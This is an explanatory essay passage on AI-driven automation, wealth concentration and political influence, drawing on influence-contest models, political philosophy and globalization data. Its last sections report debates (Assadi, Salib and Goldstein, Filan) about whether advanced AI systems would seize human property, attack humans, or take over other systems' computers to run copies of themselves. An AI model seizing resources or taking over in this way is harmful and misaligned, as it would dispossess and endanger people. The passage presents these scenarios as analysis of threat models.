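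Votes come closest to being position-defined, which is why the commoners in Axelsen and Nielsen's example lose rank when aristocrats get a second vote. Lobbying is position-sensitive, because money buys political influence only where institutions allow it. Cass suggests that having less wealth than others would be much less threatening if extra wealth bought only consumer goods. He cites some precedent in Adam Smith's account of early commerce, in which great landowners gave up their power over others for "trinkets and baubles". AI owners who bought yachts instead of newspapers would likewise have less power over everyone else, but nothing guarantees that they will spend their money this way.

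Agenda-setting, the power to decide which questions come up, is scarce in Hirsch's sense. If a parliament has time for twenty bills a year and the owners propose nineteen of them, outsiders with 99% of the votes must choose almost entirely among options that the owners wrote.

Control over one's own life is the kind of influence that depends least on how much others have. Someone who gains enough money to refuse a bad job or leave a bad marriage has more of that control, whatever others own. A fall in the outsiders' share of the economy therefore does not show that they control less of their own lives. It would also be a mistake to treat their greater freedom in private life as evidence that they have more say in public decisions.

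### A model of a contest for influence

Economists often model lobbying and other contests with a formula that converts each side's spending into a share of influence:

Outsiders' share = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Here x is the outsiders' spending, y is the owners' spending, and the exponent r measures how much a spending advantage counts. If r is 1, influence is proportional to spending, and if r is 2, a side that spends twice as much as the other has four times the influence. The share can represent the chance of winning a single dispute or the fraction of many disputes won.

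Suppose first that both groups spend all their income on the contest. With r at 2, the outsiders' spending counts as 500 × 500 = 250,000 and the owners' as 9,500 × 9,500 = 90,250,000. The outsiders' share is 250,000 out of 90,500,000, or about 0.28%.

| Exponent r | Outsiders' share before (50 against 50) | Outsiders' share after (500 against 9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 18.7% |
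| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.015% |

In this model, influence depends only on the ratio of the two groups' spending. If both groups' incomes had grown a hundredfold, the outsiders would still have half the influence. Because the owners' income grows 190-fold instead, the outsiders' tenfold gain doesn't increase their influence.

Whether narrowing the gap would help also depends on the exponent. With r at 1, cutting the owners' spending from 9,500 to 4,500 would double the outsiders' share to 10%, as Brighouse and Swift would expect. With an extremely high exponent, the bigger spender nearly always wins, so even cutting the owners' spending to 600 would barely raise the outsiders' share. This resembles Tyssedal's case of the three jobs. The exponent is an assumption and will differ between institutions. It may be low where officials read every submission with equal care,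 and high where the highest bidder buys the only television channel.

The result changes a great deal with the rules and with how much each side spends. The following figures assume that the outsiders are 99% of the voters and all vote the same way:

| Situation | Outsiders' share if r is 1 | Outsiders' share if r is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups spend all their income | 5% | 0.28% |
| Outsiders spend 10% of their income, owners 1% | 34% | 22% |
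| Each group may spend at most 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Votes count for half, spending for half | 52% | 50% |
| One vote per person decides everything | 99% | 99% |

Equal votes and spending caps can therefore protect the outsiders' influence even if their share of the economy collapses. But lobbying also affects how people vote, so the last two rows overstate the outsiders' influence. A spending cap would also fail to limit influence that costs nothing extra, such as an owner's power to decide how a popular AI system answers political questions.

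In the model, the owners act as a single group opposed to the outsiders. If the owners instead split evenly over a law, with 4,750 units on each side, the outsiders' 500 units would give whichever side they joined the larger budget. With an extremely high exponent, the outsiders would decide whether the law passed. Small groups can be powerful in this way only on questions that divide the large ones, and few owners are likely to favor a law that gives away the owners' wealth.

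A defender of the rising-tide argument could reply that there is now more for people to influence. Before the change, the outsiders had half the say over 100 units, which is like controlling 50. With r at 1, they now have 5% of the say over 10,000, which is like controlling 500. On this measure, their influence has grown tenfold. With r at 2, it has fallen from 50 units to about 28. The reply works best for decisions that people can divide, such as how to spend a budget. A decision to go to war cannot be divided, so a group with 5% of the say does not get to decide 5% of it.

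Even when one side's share of influence rises by as much as the other's falls, the two changes may not matter equally. Drissen therefore prefers to call positional competition "win-lose" rather than zero-sum, since it can harm the loser much more or much less than it benefits the winner. If passing a law requires 95% and the owners' share rises from 90% to 96%, they can now ignore everyone else, and the outsiders lose their only veto.

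### The citizen of a large country

A sufficientarian can answer all this by saying that people need enough say, not an equal say or any particular share. The example of large countries seems to support this view. In a country with 200 million voters, each voter's share of a national decision is 100,000 times smaller than a voter's share of a local decision in a town of 2,000 voters. Hardly anyone thinks that this wrongs the citizens of the large country.

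A person's share of influence can also shrink without injustice. When women won the vote, each man's share of the electorate fell by roughly half, and men had no valid complaint. Defenders of the rising-tide argument are therefore right that a smaller share is not a wrong in itself, and critics need to show more than that the share fell.

But in both examples every voter still has the same number of votes. Each voter's share shrank because more people received equal votes, so no one gained power over anyone else. In the running example, suppose there are 99 outsiders and one owner. The owner begins with 99 times as much influence as the average outsider and ends with almost 1,900 times as much. The number of people has not changed, so the large-country example does not show that the fall in the outsiders' share is harmless.

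A citizen of a large country can also join with others to form a majority and replace the government, even though each vote counts for little. Outsiders whose combined influence is 5% cannot do this, however well they organize. An assessor should therefore consider not only each person's share of influence, but also the combined share of the group whose interests are at stake and how much influence its members have relative to others.

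A group can lose a vote without having too little influence. Dworkin's *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* describes the legal scholar John Hart Ely's view that a minority with equal voting power can lose just because its views are unpopular and its members are few. Outsiders who wanted a robot tax would be in this position if they lost a fair vote because most outsiders opposed it, but not if they lost because the owners controlled the debate.

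### Equal votes and unequal persuasion

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a person's political *impact* from their *influence*. Impact is the difference you can make on your own by voting. Influence also includes the difference you can make by persuading or inducing others to vote as you do. Two citizens with one vote each have equal impact even if one of them owns a television network.

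Equal impact is therefore not enough to answer complaints about the power of the rich. Dworkin nonetheless rejected equal influence as an ideal. Some people have more influence because they argue well, have earned trust or care more about politics, and preventing this would mean discouraging them from taking part. He thought that people who object to a rich person's influence are really objecting to unjust wealth. On that view, whether the owners have too much influence depends largely on whether they are entitled to 9,500 units, a question Rawls and Nozick would answer differently. A difficulty for Dworkin is that people who accept the owners' wealth as fair may still object to their buying elections with it.

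Rawls avoids this difficulty by requiring that the political liberties have their *fair value*. Estlund's *Political Quality* explains that this requires roughly equal opportunities to influence political outcomes, whatever people's wealth, as well as equal political rights in law. Rawls does not let the difference principle justify unequal influence, although it can justify unequal incomes. An arrangement that left outsiders with the vote but only a twentieth of others' opportunity to affect laws would fail his test, even if the outsiders were rich.

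One reason to treat influence differently from income is that influence is competitive. Letting some people have more money can enlarge the total enough that everyone gets more, but letting some people have more influence cannot give everyone more influence. Estlund replies that an unequal division of influence might still be better for everyone overall, because it might produce better laws. Almost nobody wants to govern by coin toss, even though it would give everyone equal influence. Estlund argues that if equal influence can be achieved only by reducing political discussion, the loss in the quality of decisions may outweigh the gain in fairness.

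The owners could use Estlund's reply to argue that their AI systems improve public debate. But it would give them only limited support, because Estlund also holds that great inequality of influence makes decisions worse, and that even the inequality when he wrote was excessive. His argument permits a moderate gap that adds to public debate, but not one that lets a few people drown out everyone else.

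Rawls's commitment to equal votes also has limits. Li (2022) calls him "at best agnostic" about equal votes, since he thinks departures from one person, one vote can be compatible with justice. Estlund, in *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, quotes Rawls as saying that the purpose of political liberty is not to satisfy anyone's "quest for power". Rawls can therefore defend the outsiders' influence as part of a just society without assuming that influence is worth having for its own sake.

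### What "enough say" could mean

Frankfurt's concession about money and power leaves sufficientarians with the harder task of saying how much influence is enough without referring to how much others have.

One could define "enough say" as a fixed set of rights, such as one vote and the freedom to speak, petition and sue. The outsiders could keep all of these rights as their share of influence fell from 50% to 0.28%, and an assessor using this definition would record no change. They would also count as having enough say in a country where everyone else had a thousand votes each, so the definition needs at least a rule about how many votes others may have.

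Defining "enough" influence by its results works no better. If outsiders have enough say whenever laws serve their interests, then so do the subjects of Lovett's benevolent dictator, who have no say.

A more promising definition is the ability to block harmful laws. If a law needs two-thirds of the votes, any group with more than a third can stop it. This is less than an equal say, so it is an alternative to equality. But a third is a share, and whether the outsiders have it depends on how much everyone else has. If others gained enough votes, the outsiders would lose their veto without losing any votes.

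The philosophers Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Justin Tosi suggest that people might relate to each other as "sufficients" even if they are not equals. For example, a boss may have more power than an employee if the boss's powers are limited and the employee could work elsewhere. Cass agrees that this can be acceptable but thinks the reason is that the two are still equal citizens outside work. The employee can vote for a party that wants stricter labor laws, and the boss has only one vote against it. If the boss also controlled the legislature, the boss could remove the limits at any time.

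The case for an absolute standard is strongest for control over one's own life. A right to remain in your home, choose your religion and refuse medical treatment can be enough however much control others have over their own homes and bodies. Constitutions often protect such matters from ordinary majorities through provisions that Dworkin calls "disabling", because they limit what even a majority may do. He gives free speech and due process as examples. A right of this kind makes relative influence matter less, because what it protects is not open to a contest that the owners could win. But the right still depends on a court that can rule against the owners and on officials who will carry out the ruling, and the owners may have more influence than anyone over both.

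## What globalization shows about rising incomes and falling shares

No society has yet replaced most of its workers with machines, so any test of the rising-tide argument has to come from other changes that raised most people's incomes, but some far more than others. Globalization since the late 1980s is the largest recent example. The best-known graph of global income growth in this period is the elephant curve, which the economists Christoph Lakner and Branko Milanovic first published in 2013.

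### How the elephant curve works

Nobody surveys the incomes of the whole world, so Lakner and Milanovic (2015), in *Global Income Distribution*, combined 565 national household surveys from around 1988, 1993, 1998, 2003 and 2008. They built the curve in four steps:

1. They divided each country's people into ten groups of equal size, from poorest to richest, and gave everyone in a group its average income (or spending, if the survey recorded that instead).
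2. They converted these amounts into dollars, adjusting for inflation and for price differences between countries.
3. They ranked the groups from all countries together and cut the ranking into slices of 5% of the people, with the top 1% as a separate slice.
4. They calculated how much each slice's average income grew between 1988 and 2008, and plotted that growth against the slice's place in the ranking.

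The line is high around the middle, drops almost to zero around the 80th to 85th percentile, and rises steeply at the end, like an elephant with its trunk raised.

| Place in the world ranking | Yearly income, 1988 | Yearly income, 2008 | Growth | Gain in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 10% | $201 | $251 | 25% | $50 |
| 50th to 60th percentile | $791 | $1,359 | 72% | $568 |
| 80th to 90th percentile | $7,414 | $7,754 | 5% | $340 |
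| Top 1% | $38,964 | $64,213 | 65% | $25,249 |
| World average | $3,295 | $4,097 | 24% | $802 |

The curve shows percentages, which can hide very different amounts of money. The top 1% had 49 times the income of the group just above the middle in 1988 and 47 times in 2008, so the middle group caught up slightly in relative terms. But the gap between them grew from about $38,000 to $63,000 a year. The richest 5% received 44% of the increase in world income.

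### Places in the ranking are not people

The curve cannot directly show that lower-middle-class incomes in rich countries stagnated while Chinese workers and the global elite prospered, though many commentators read the dip that way. It compares whoever held a place in the income distribution in 1988 with whoever held it in 2008. In *What's Happening to the World Income Distribution?*, Kharas and Seidel (2018) point out that the bottom slice consisted largely of Chinese, Indians and other Asians in 1988, but mostly of Indians, Nigerians and other Africans in 2008.

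Population growth alone can change the shape of the curve. *Examining an elephant* (Corlett, 2016), an analysis for the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, gives the example of the poorest tenth of Americans, who were between the 70th and 75th percentiles of global income in 1988. As poorer countries' populations grew, these Americans moved up to between the 75th and 80th. The richest urban Chinese, whose incomes were lower, took their old place, so the average income there fell even though nobody had become poorer. Corlett calculated that if populations had grown but no group's income had changed, income around the 75th percentile would have fallen by about a quarter.

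The list of countries also changed, because several large, poor countries, including the Democratic Republic of Congo, had data for 2008 but not for 1988. When Corlett used only countries with data for both years, average growth rose from 24% to 32%. When he also held each country's share of the population constant, it rose to 41%, and growth was at least 26% at every point on the curve except the poorest 1%.

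Japan and the former Soviet bloc account for much of the remaining weakness in income growth among rich countries. Incomes in Eastern Europe collapsed after 1988, for reasons largely unrelated to Chinese competition. The Japanese figures are probably wrong, since they show incomes falling by 24% between 2002 and 2008 while output per person rose by 8%. Average income in the other rich countries grew by 52% over the twenty years.

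Lakner and Milanovic knew that different people can hold the same place in the global income distribution over time, so they also followed the same national income groups, and they still found the dip. Incomes grew most slowly for the groups that started around the 85th percentile, most of whose members were in the poorer half of the population in rich countries. Corlett's results are therefore consistent with a real dip, but they show that it was shallower for most Western countries than the famous graph suggests and that its depth varied greatly from one country to another.

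### Later versions of the curve

Kharas and Seidel updated the price data, added surveys and moved the period to 1993–2013. Their preferred version covers 97.5% of the world's population. When they followed the same national groups over time, the trunk disappeared and the curve sloped downward, because incomes generally grew faster for people who started poorer. The richest tenth in countries such as the United States, Japan and France gained only about 13% in twenty years.

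Household surveys miss many of the very rich, however. The World Inequality Lab, a research group that uses tax records to fill this gap, got a very different result. According to the American Economic Association's *The elephant curve* (2019), the Lab found that the richest 1% captured more than twice as much of the world's income growth as the poorest half. Kharas and Seidel accept that tax records are better for top incomes, but they object that the Lab measured income before taxes and transfers, which exaggerates gaps in living standards. They add that the Lab had data on how income was distributed in only 53 countries, with 65% of the world's people. It estimated the distribution in other countries from their neighbors, applying a pattern based on China and India even to Japan.

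More recent figures from the World Inequality Lab put yearly growth since 1980 at 1.8% for the poorest half of the world, 1.2% for the richest tenth and 1.1% overall. Growth was above average at both ends, so it must have been below average for the 40% in between. The dip in the curve therefore also appears, roughly, in different data covering a longer period.

Milanovic has also revised the picture. His *Global income inequality* (2022) describes "probably the greatest reshuffling of world incomes since the industrial revolution", and *The Three Eras of Global Inequality, 1820–2020* (2024) attributes the recent fall in global inequality mainly to rising incomes in Asia, especially China. Absolute income gaps still grew over the same thirty years.

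### Looking for large gains with a falling share

The rising-tide argument is about people who gain a lot while others gain more. If the original curve were right about the lower middle class of the rich world, that group would be a poor test of the argument, because its incomes would have risen by only 5% in twenty years. Its discontent could be about stagnation rather than relative decline.

Corlett's corrections make rich countries a better test, but we also need to ask whom people in those countries fell behind. According to Lakner and Milanovic, average income in rich countries was 24 times the Chinese average in 1988 and 10 times in 2008. The gap in dollars still grew. A person's place in the world income ranking is a bad measure of influence, since national governments make most of the political decisions that affect people. A French worker who slips down the ranking because Chinese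 workers are doing well has the same say in French elections as before.

Other groups fit the argument more closely. The figures below cover 1988 to 2008 and come from Lakner and Milanovic's data, some of them through Corlett's analysis.

| Group | Income growth | Group it fell behind | That group's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 60% of Americans | 20–30% | Richest tenth of Americans | 68% |
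| Chinese groups near the middle of the national distribution | About 170% | Richest tenth of Chinese | About 530% |
| Indians | 34% | Chinese | 229% |

The middle Chinese groups are the clearest case of large gains with relative decline. Their incomes multiplied by 2.7 and China's average by 3.3, so their incomes fell by almost a fifth relative to the average. Few people would say this left them worse off. But they could not vote in national elections before or after the boom, so their case is good evidence about living standards but only weak evidence about losing influence.

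India may have grown richer while falling in the global income rankings. Lakner and Milanovic found that its position had barely moved by 2008, but the People's Archive of Rural India's *World Inequality Report 2026*, a summary of the World Inequality Lab's report, describes a clear decline between 1980 and 2025. A larger share of Indians were in the middle 40% of the world in 1980, and almost all are now in the bottom half. Yet India's economy has grown much faster than those of rich countries this century, according to Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*. Milanovic says in *Remarks of Branko Milanovic* that countries that go down in the rankings "do not necessarily go down in real incomes".

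Indian voters lost no say over India's government when Chinese incomes overtook theirs. The poorer Americans are more like the outsiders, because the people they fell behind compete with them for influence over the same government. But their gains were much smaller than the outsiders' tenfold increase. They may have been smaller still, because in another data set Corlett reports, the poorer half of working-age American households gained only 8% between 1986 and 2013, while the richest tenth gained 50%.

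So none of the three groups both gained a lot and clearly lost political influence. The Chinese and Indian gains also depended on work that firms needed people to do, and that kind of catch-up growth would end under full automation.

### Import competition and voting

Commentators used the elephant curve to explain Donald Trump's election and Britain's vote to leave the European Union, both in 2016. Kharas and Seidel object that no Americans were between the 80th and 84th global percentiles in 1988, and that only 36% of the people in that range lived in the United States, Canada or Western Europe. Middle-class Americans were above the 90th percentile. Kharas and Seidel recommend using national data to explain national politics.

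Studies of import competition compare places within a country. An American town that made furniture, for example, faced far more Chinese competition than one that made aircraft. The economist David Autor and three colleagues used such differences to estimate how Chinese imports affected presidential elections between 2000 and 2016. American demand could also have raised imports, so they used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the effect of its growing strength as an exporter. Areas that faced more competition moved further toward the Republicans. They estimated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the 2016 election.

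Even a small effect on votes could have produced that result, because Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point. The economist Italo Colantone and the political scientist Piero Stanig used a similar method in Britain and found more support for leaving the European Union in regions where Chinese imports had hit local industry harder. People there seemed to respond to how their region was doing as well as to their own finances.

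Other researchers give more weight to culture and status. The political scientist Diana Mutz used surveys that questioned the same Americans in 2012 and 2016, and found that worsening personal finances did little to predict who moved toward Trump. A better predictor was the feeling that traditionally dominant groups, or the United States itself, were losing their position. The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalyzed the data and concluded that they were consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status. The two explanations are hard to separate because a town can lose both income and standing when a factory closes.

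Many people lost their jobs to import competition, so the trade studies mostly show how voters react to absolute losses, which the rising-tide argument does not defend. If Mutz is right, people may also turn against the existing order when they lose status without becoming poorer. Making the outsiders richer would then not be enough to ensure the political stability that Mowshowitz and others assume. Anyone who cites the 2016 votes as proof that relative decline provokes a backlash has to show that the voters in question had not simply lost income.

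### Whether falling behind makes people unhappy

The welfare version of the claim depends on how people feel about having less than others, and research on relative income suggests that they mind. In an American study, Erzo Luttmer found that among people with similar incomes, those with higher-earning neighbors were less happy. The effect was about as large as that of a similar fall in their own income. Kharas and Seidel cite this work as evidence that people compare themselves with neighbors and compatriots rather than with the whole world.

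Far more research has been done on whether people are less happy in more unequal places. *The Spirit Level*, by the epidemiologists Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett, popularized the view that they are. In 2026 the social psychologist Nicolas Sommet and his colleagues published a meta-analysis in *Nature* that pooled the results of 168 studies covering more than 11 million people. According to the LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026), the average effect of inequality on wellbeing and mental health was equivalent to zero. This means the data rule out an average effect large enough to matter, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect.

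The team tried 1,536 alternative statistical models and repeated the analysis with a worldwide Gallup survey of up to 2 million people. It also asked other researchers for unpublished results, since journals tend to reject studies that find nothing. The main weakness is that about 80% of the underlying research had a high risk of bias. Still, *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness* (Sommet and Elliot, 2022) had already found effects equivalent to zero within the United States. Earlier reviews had found small effects. One, described in *The association between income inequality and adult mental health*, pooled nine studies and found a tiny link with mental health problems, of 0.06 standard deviations, although another found a 19% higher risk of depression in more unequal populations.

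The average also combines different results: inequality was associated with worse mental health in low-income groups and during high inflation, but when prices were stable the association was neutral or slightly positive. Sommet concludes that to improve wellbeing, governments should focus on reducing poverty and worry less about the gap between rich and poor.

### How both findings can be true

The relative-income studies and the meta-analysis seem to conflict, but they measure different things. Inequality is a fact about how widely incomes in a place are spread. Relative income is a fact about one person's position compared with other people's. Suppose a person's happiness score equals their own income minus half the average income in their town:

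| Town | Incomes | Average income | Happiness scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Everyone has 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Unequal | Half have 30, half have 70 | 50 | 5 and 45 | 25 |
| Mostly richer | A few have 50, most have slightly more than 100 | 100 | 0 for those with 50 | About 50 |

Everyone in these towns cares about what others have. Yet the equal and unequal towns have the same average score, so a study of inequality would find no effect. A study of relative income would compare two people who each have 50, one in the equal town and one in the richer town, and would find scores of 25 and 0.

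In the same formula, the result depends on whom the outsiders compare themselves with. With 99 outsiders and one owner, each outsider's income rises from about 0.5 to about 5, while the average for everyone rises from 1 to 100. If outsiders compare themselves with that average, their score falls from about 0 to about −45. If they compare themselves only with other outsiders, it rises from about 0.25 to about 2.5. People tend to compare themselves with their neighbors, which makes the second result more likely, but owners whose lives are constantly on display could become part of the comparison. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how people react to gaps this large.

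*Dos Capital* cites the meta-analysis to argue that extreme wealth inequality need not be a problem in a world with advanced AI. The meta-analysis is evidence against the claim that inequality by itself makes most people miserable. But it covers existing societies, and the outsiders' society would be far more unequal than any country on record. It also measures how people feel, so it cannot show whether they have a fair say or whether anyone could take their money. *Dos Capital* itself quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says the rational fear about inequality is that the rich will use their money to tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy up the news media. People can be content while this happens, especially if they do not know about it.

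## When the strong have reason to respect the property of the weak

Outsiders who are content with 500 units can still lose them. A promise by the owners to leave that property alone is only as reliable as their reasons for honoring it once they want nothing from the outsiders.

### Promises that outlast the leverage behind them

A commitment problem arises when a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it would benefit from breaking it. The political scientist James Fearon used the idea in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) to explain why rational states go to war. His puzzle is that states fight even though war is destructive and some settlement should therefore nearly always suit both sides better. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of two sides with even chances of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over.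 Each side can expect 40% from the war, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might fight anyway. They may misjudge each other's strength, because each has reasons to misrepresent its own, or they may not trust each other to keep the settlement. A weakening state may attack early because its rival cannot credibly promise to stay moderate after becoming stronger. Powell (2006) traces the commitment problems Fearon describes to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

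AI could cause such a shift between owners and outsiders. Suppose the outsiders can still stop the change by striking, but agree not to in return for a promise of 2,000 of the future 10,000 units. Later, machines do all the work. A fight would destroy only 2% of the economy, and the owners would have a 99% chance of winning. They can expect 9,702 units from fighting but only 8,000 from keeping their promise. The outsiders can expect 98 from a fight, so the owners can force a new deal that leaves the outsiders between 98 and 298. This can happen even if the owners were sincere when they made the promise.

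The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe the same problem within countries. A poor majority can sometimes threaten a revolution, and a frightened elite then promises to share its wealth. Once the threat passes, the elite has little reason to keep its promise. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is why elites have extended the vote, which gives the majority lasting power. By the same logic, outsiders with leverage should ask for lasting control, such as a veto over changes to property law, not just payments. But even a veto protects them only as long as police and officials, or the machines that replace them, enforce it.

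### Why 49 states do not rob Alaska

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that the strong can have good reason to respect the property of people who have no leverage. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded. The essay proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own property so that they would have something to lose in a revolt. Most of its reasoning applies to human owners too.

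Property in Alaska, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could seize it, since they could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and could easily win a civil war. They leave it alone partly out of concern for Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that a seizure would make everyone's property less secure. People elsewhere would fear that they were next. Even those whose property stayed safe would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. Assadi's main evidence is the collapse of the Russian economy after the Bolsheviks' mass confiscations.

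In Assadi's account, secure property is a *focal point*, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to, much as drivers keep to one side of the road. Because the arrangement does not depend on affection, shared values, equal strength or direct trade, AI systems would have a reason to respect people's property even after human labor had become worthless and people lived entirely off what they owned.

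In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan objected that the AI systems could cut off everyone who does nothing useful and leave everyone else alone. Assadi answered, much as Barnett does, that the weakest systems will one day become useless too and would then be cut off next. Greenblatt's objection about successors that share their makers' goals also applies here.

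Filan then imagined that the best systems did 60% of the work and would never become obsolete. Assadi replied that the weaker systems doing the other 40% might respond to a seizure with something like a general strike, refusing to work for the same pay. Filan pointed out that the best systems could take over the strikers' computers and run copies of themselves. Assadi thought the strikers might destroy the computers first, and that an economy would still need small, cheap systems for simple jobs. Neither had evidence about how well the strong would guard their computers.

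If the owners are people, the question is whether small owners would resist a seizure of the outsiders' property for fear that larger owners would rob them next.

### Three conditions that would break the rule

Assadi accepts that the argument fails if the strong can switch to a property rule that suits them better, and considers three such rules. The last column of the table adapts them to human owners.

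| Whose property the new rule protects | Why the strong would not fear being next | If people own the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant AI's | It needs nobody else | One company or government is far ahead of all others |
| Only that of AI systems that coordinate far better than people | They can agree on whom to rob and stop there | A few owners can make binding deals that outsiders cannot join |
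| Only AI systems' | No AI system can turn into a human | The law protects only a closed class of owners |

One AI could become dominant if it improved its own software so fast that nothing else kept up. At the start of 2026, Assadi put the chance of such rapid self-improvement at 5–10%, reasoning that it would have to happen with a fixed supply of chips and data the AI generated itself. If progress is slower, AI systems will spend years working within the existing property system and come to depend on it.

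Assadi also doubts that AI systems will coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties hide information from each other and struggle to make binding commitments. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. Among people who share a legal system, the more sophisticated also don't usually rob the less sophisticated. Amazon is far better at organizing people and contracts than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't rob the seller. However, Amazon does not control the police, and it would gain little by stealing an ice cream cart. Filan suggested that future systems might cooperate in ways that people cannot join, perhaps by running accurate simulations of each other before making a deal. Assadi answered that some AI systems would also be unable to cooperate this way and would fear being excluded along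 with humans.

On the third rule, Assadi sees no reason for AI systems to unite against humans when they could form coalitions that include both, unless people give them a shared grievance by denying them rights.

In the interview, Assadi put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% even if AI systems receive property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they do not. Assadi also expects AI systems to end up with most property in either case, and some people to lose what they own in future wars and revolutions.

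### Protection through trade

Salib and Goldstein also want AI systems to have rights to property and contracts, but for a different reason. In their model, humans and AI systems each decide whether to attack the other side:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

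Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

But courts can enforce small contracts, such as an exchange of computing time for a vaccine. Suppose each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack. Both sides then have a reason to keep the peace so that they can keep trading.

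Discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later gains, is a bigger problem for the model than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave it out and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, the total value of the exchanges never exceeds 3,000, however long the trade lasts. The model also works only if neither side knows when trade will end. Even then, each side has to trust the other to choose peace, because attacking is still the best response to an attack.

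Above all, people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep human labor valuable for a long time, depending on what AI systems are short of. If the systems are short of chips, they could hire people, who do not need chips to live, for simple jobs and save their computing power for more valuable ones. If they are short of energy, which people also need, they would gain by seizing the power supply and letting people starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would no longer protect people who had nothing left to offer.

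Assadi's argument does not depend on anyone wanting human labor. If the strong worry about each other, that worry could protect outsiders who live entirely on rents and dividends. Outsiders may have neither kind of protection if they have nothing to sell and everyone can easily tell them apart from the owners.

### Whether the rule could leave out one group

In January 2026, several critics quoted in *Dos Capital* questioned whether today's property rights would survive. They were responding mainly to Trammell and Patel's essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, compares human property claims to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that property has not historically been robust to changes this large.

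Yudkowsky's comparison works against anyone who assumes that legal titles are self-enforcing. Assadi does not assume this, and offers a reason why powerful AI systems might choose to respect those titles. Kulveit objects more specifically that people's share of capital, their capacity for violence and the force of their threats will all fall to zero, and that their control over the state will follow. Kulveit could be right about all of this without refuting Assadi, because Assadi's argument depends on what the strong fear from each other.

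*On owning galaxies* comes closer to a refutation. It grants that many AI systems might have an interest in respecting each other's property, but points out that people would not be part of that arrangement. *Dos Capital* expects the same pattern, since property systems have often survived when rich but powerless groups were robbed.

The comparison with Alaska is weakest here because no AI system could become a human, whereas any of the other 49 states could be the next Alaska. Human owners can become outsiders, but that risk gives them little reason for restraint if the rule depends on something they cannot lose, such as ancestry.

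Seizing property from an identifiable group can still alarm people outside it. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, whose confiscations from merchants of Jewish descent made foreign merchants reluctant to trade with the Portuguese. So the damage to confidence can range from none to a general collapse.

Property might also survive through inertia. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* argues that AI systems may do what their companies train them to do. The people in charge would be rich and have a stake in the current order, and nobody would have time to replace it. Another commenter replies that new elites often overthrow old ones during technological upheavals. Inertia is a reason to expect that property law will not disappear suddenly, but it is a weaker reason to expect it to last a century.

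### A test for seizure

A simple test shows how much depends on the damage to confidence. Seizure pays if

P > C + d × W

P is the prize, C is the cost of taking it, W is the taker's own wealth, and d is the fraction of that wealth that the seizure would destroy by making property less secure. In the running example, P is the outsiders' 500 units and W is the owners' 9,500. The figures for d are illustrative.

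| Damage to the owners' wealth (d) | Loss to the owners | Seizure pays if taking costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500 |
| 1% | 95 | 405 |
| 3% | 285 | 215 |
| 5% | 475 | 25 |
| 6% | 570 | Never pays, even if taking is free |

In effect, Assadi argues that d is large, and *On owning galaxies* argues that it is close to zero when the victims are a separate group. Neither gives an estimate. Without evidence about d, an assessor cannot tell from the size of the gap alone whether the outsiders are safe.

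A widening gap has two opposite effects. It lowers the cost of taking, because the outsiders can afford less protection relative to the owners' weapons and lawyers. But it also makes the prize smaller compared with what the owners stand to lose:

| Outsiders' share of 10,000 units | Prize | Owners' wealth | Damage above which even a free seizure does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,500 | 7,500 | 33% |
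| 5% | 500 | 9,500 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |

If d stays the same, outsiders with a very small share are safer, because robbing them is not worth even slight damage to confidence. But d may shrink too, since investors might hardly notice if a group with 0.1% of the wealth lost everything. If the damage shrinks in proportion to the prize, the outsiders gain no safety from having less to steal.

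The test also treats the owners as one party. Suppose a single owner with 95 units could seize the outsiders' 500 units alone, and the seizure destroyed 6% of every owner's wealth. That owner would gain 500 units and lose about 6, while the other owners would together lose about 564. They would have good reason to prevent the seizure, so the outsiders' safety would depend on whether those owners could stop it.

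Filan raised a worry similar to Caplan's about the ems, but with small risks adding up across AI systems rather than across generations. If each of 200 independent systems had a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure, the chance that at least one tried would be about 63%. The first seizure would weaken the rule against taking property, so the other systems would have less reason to protect it. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and suggested that AI systems might police each other.

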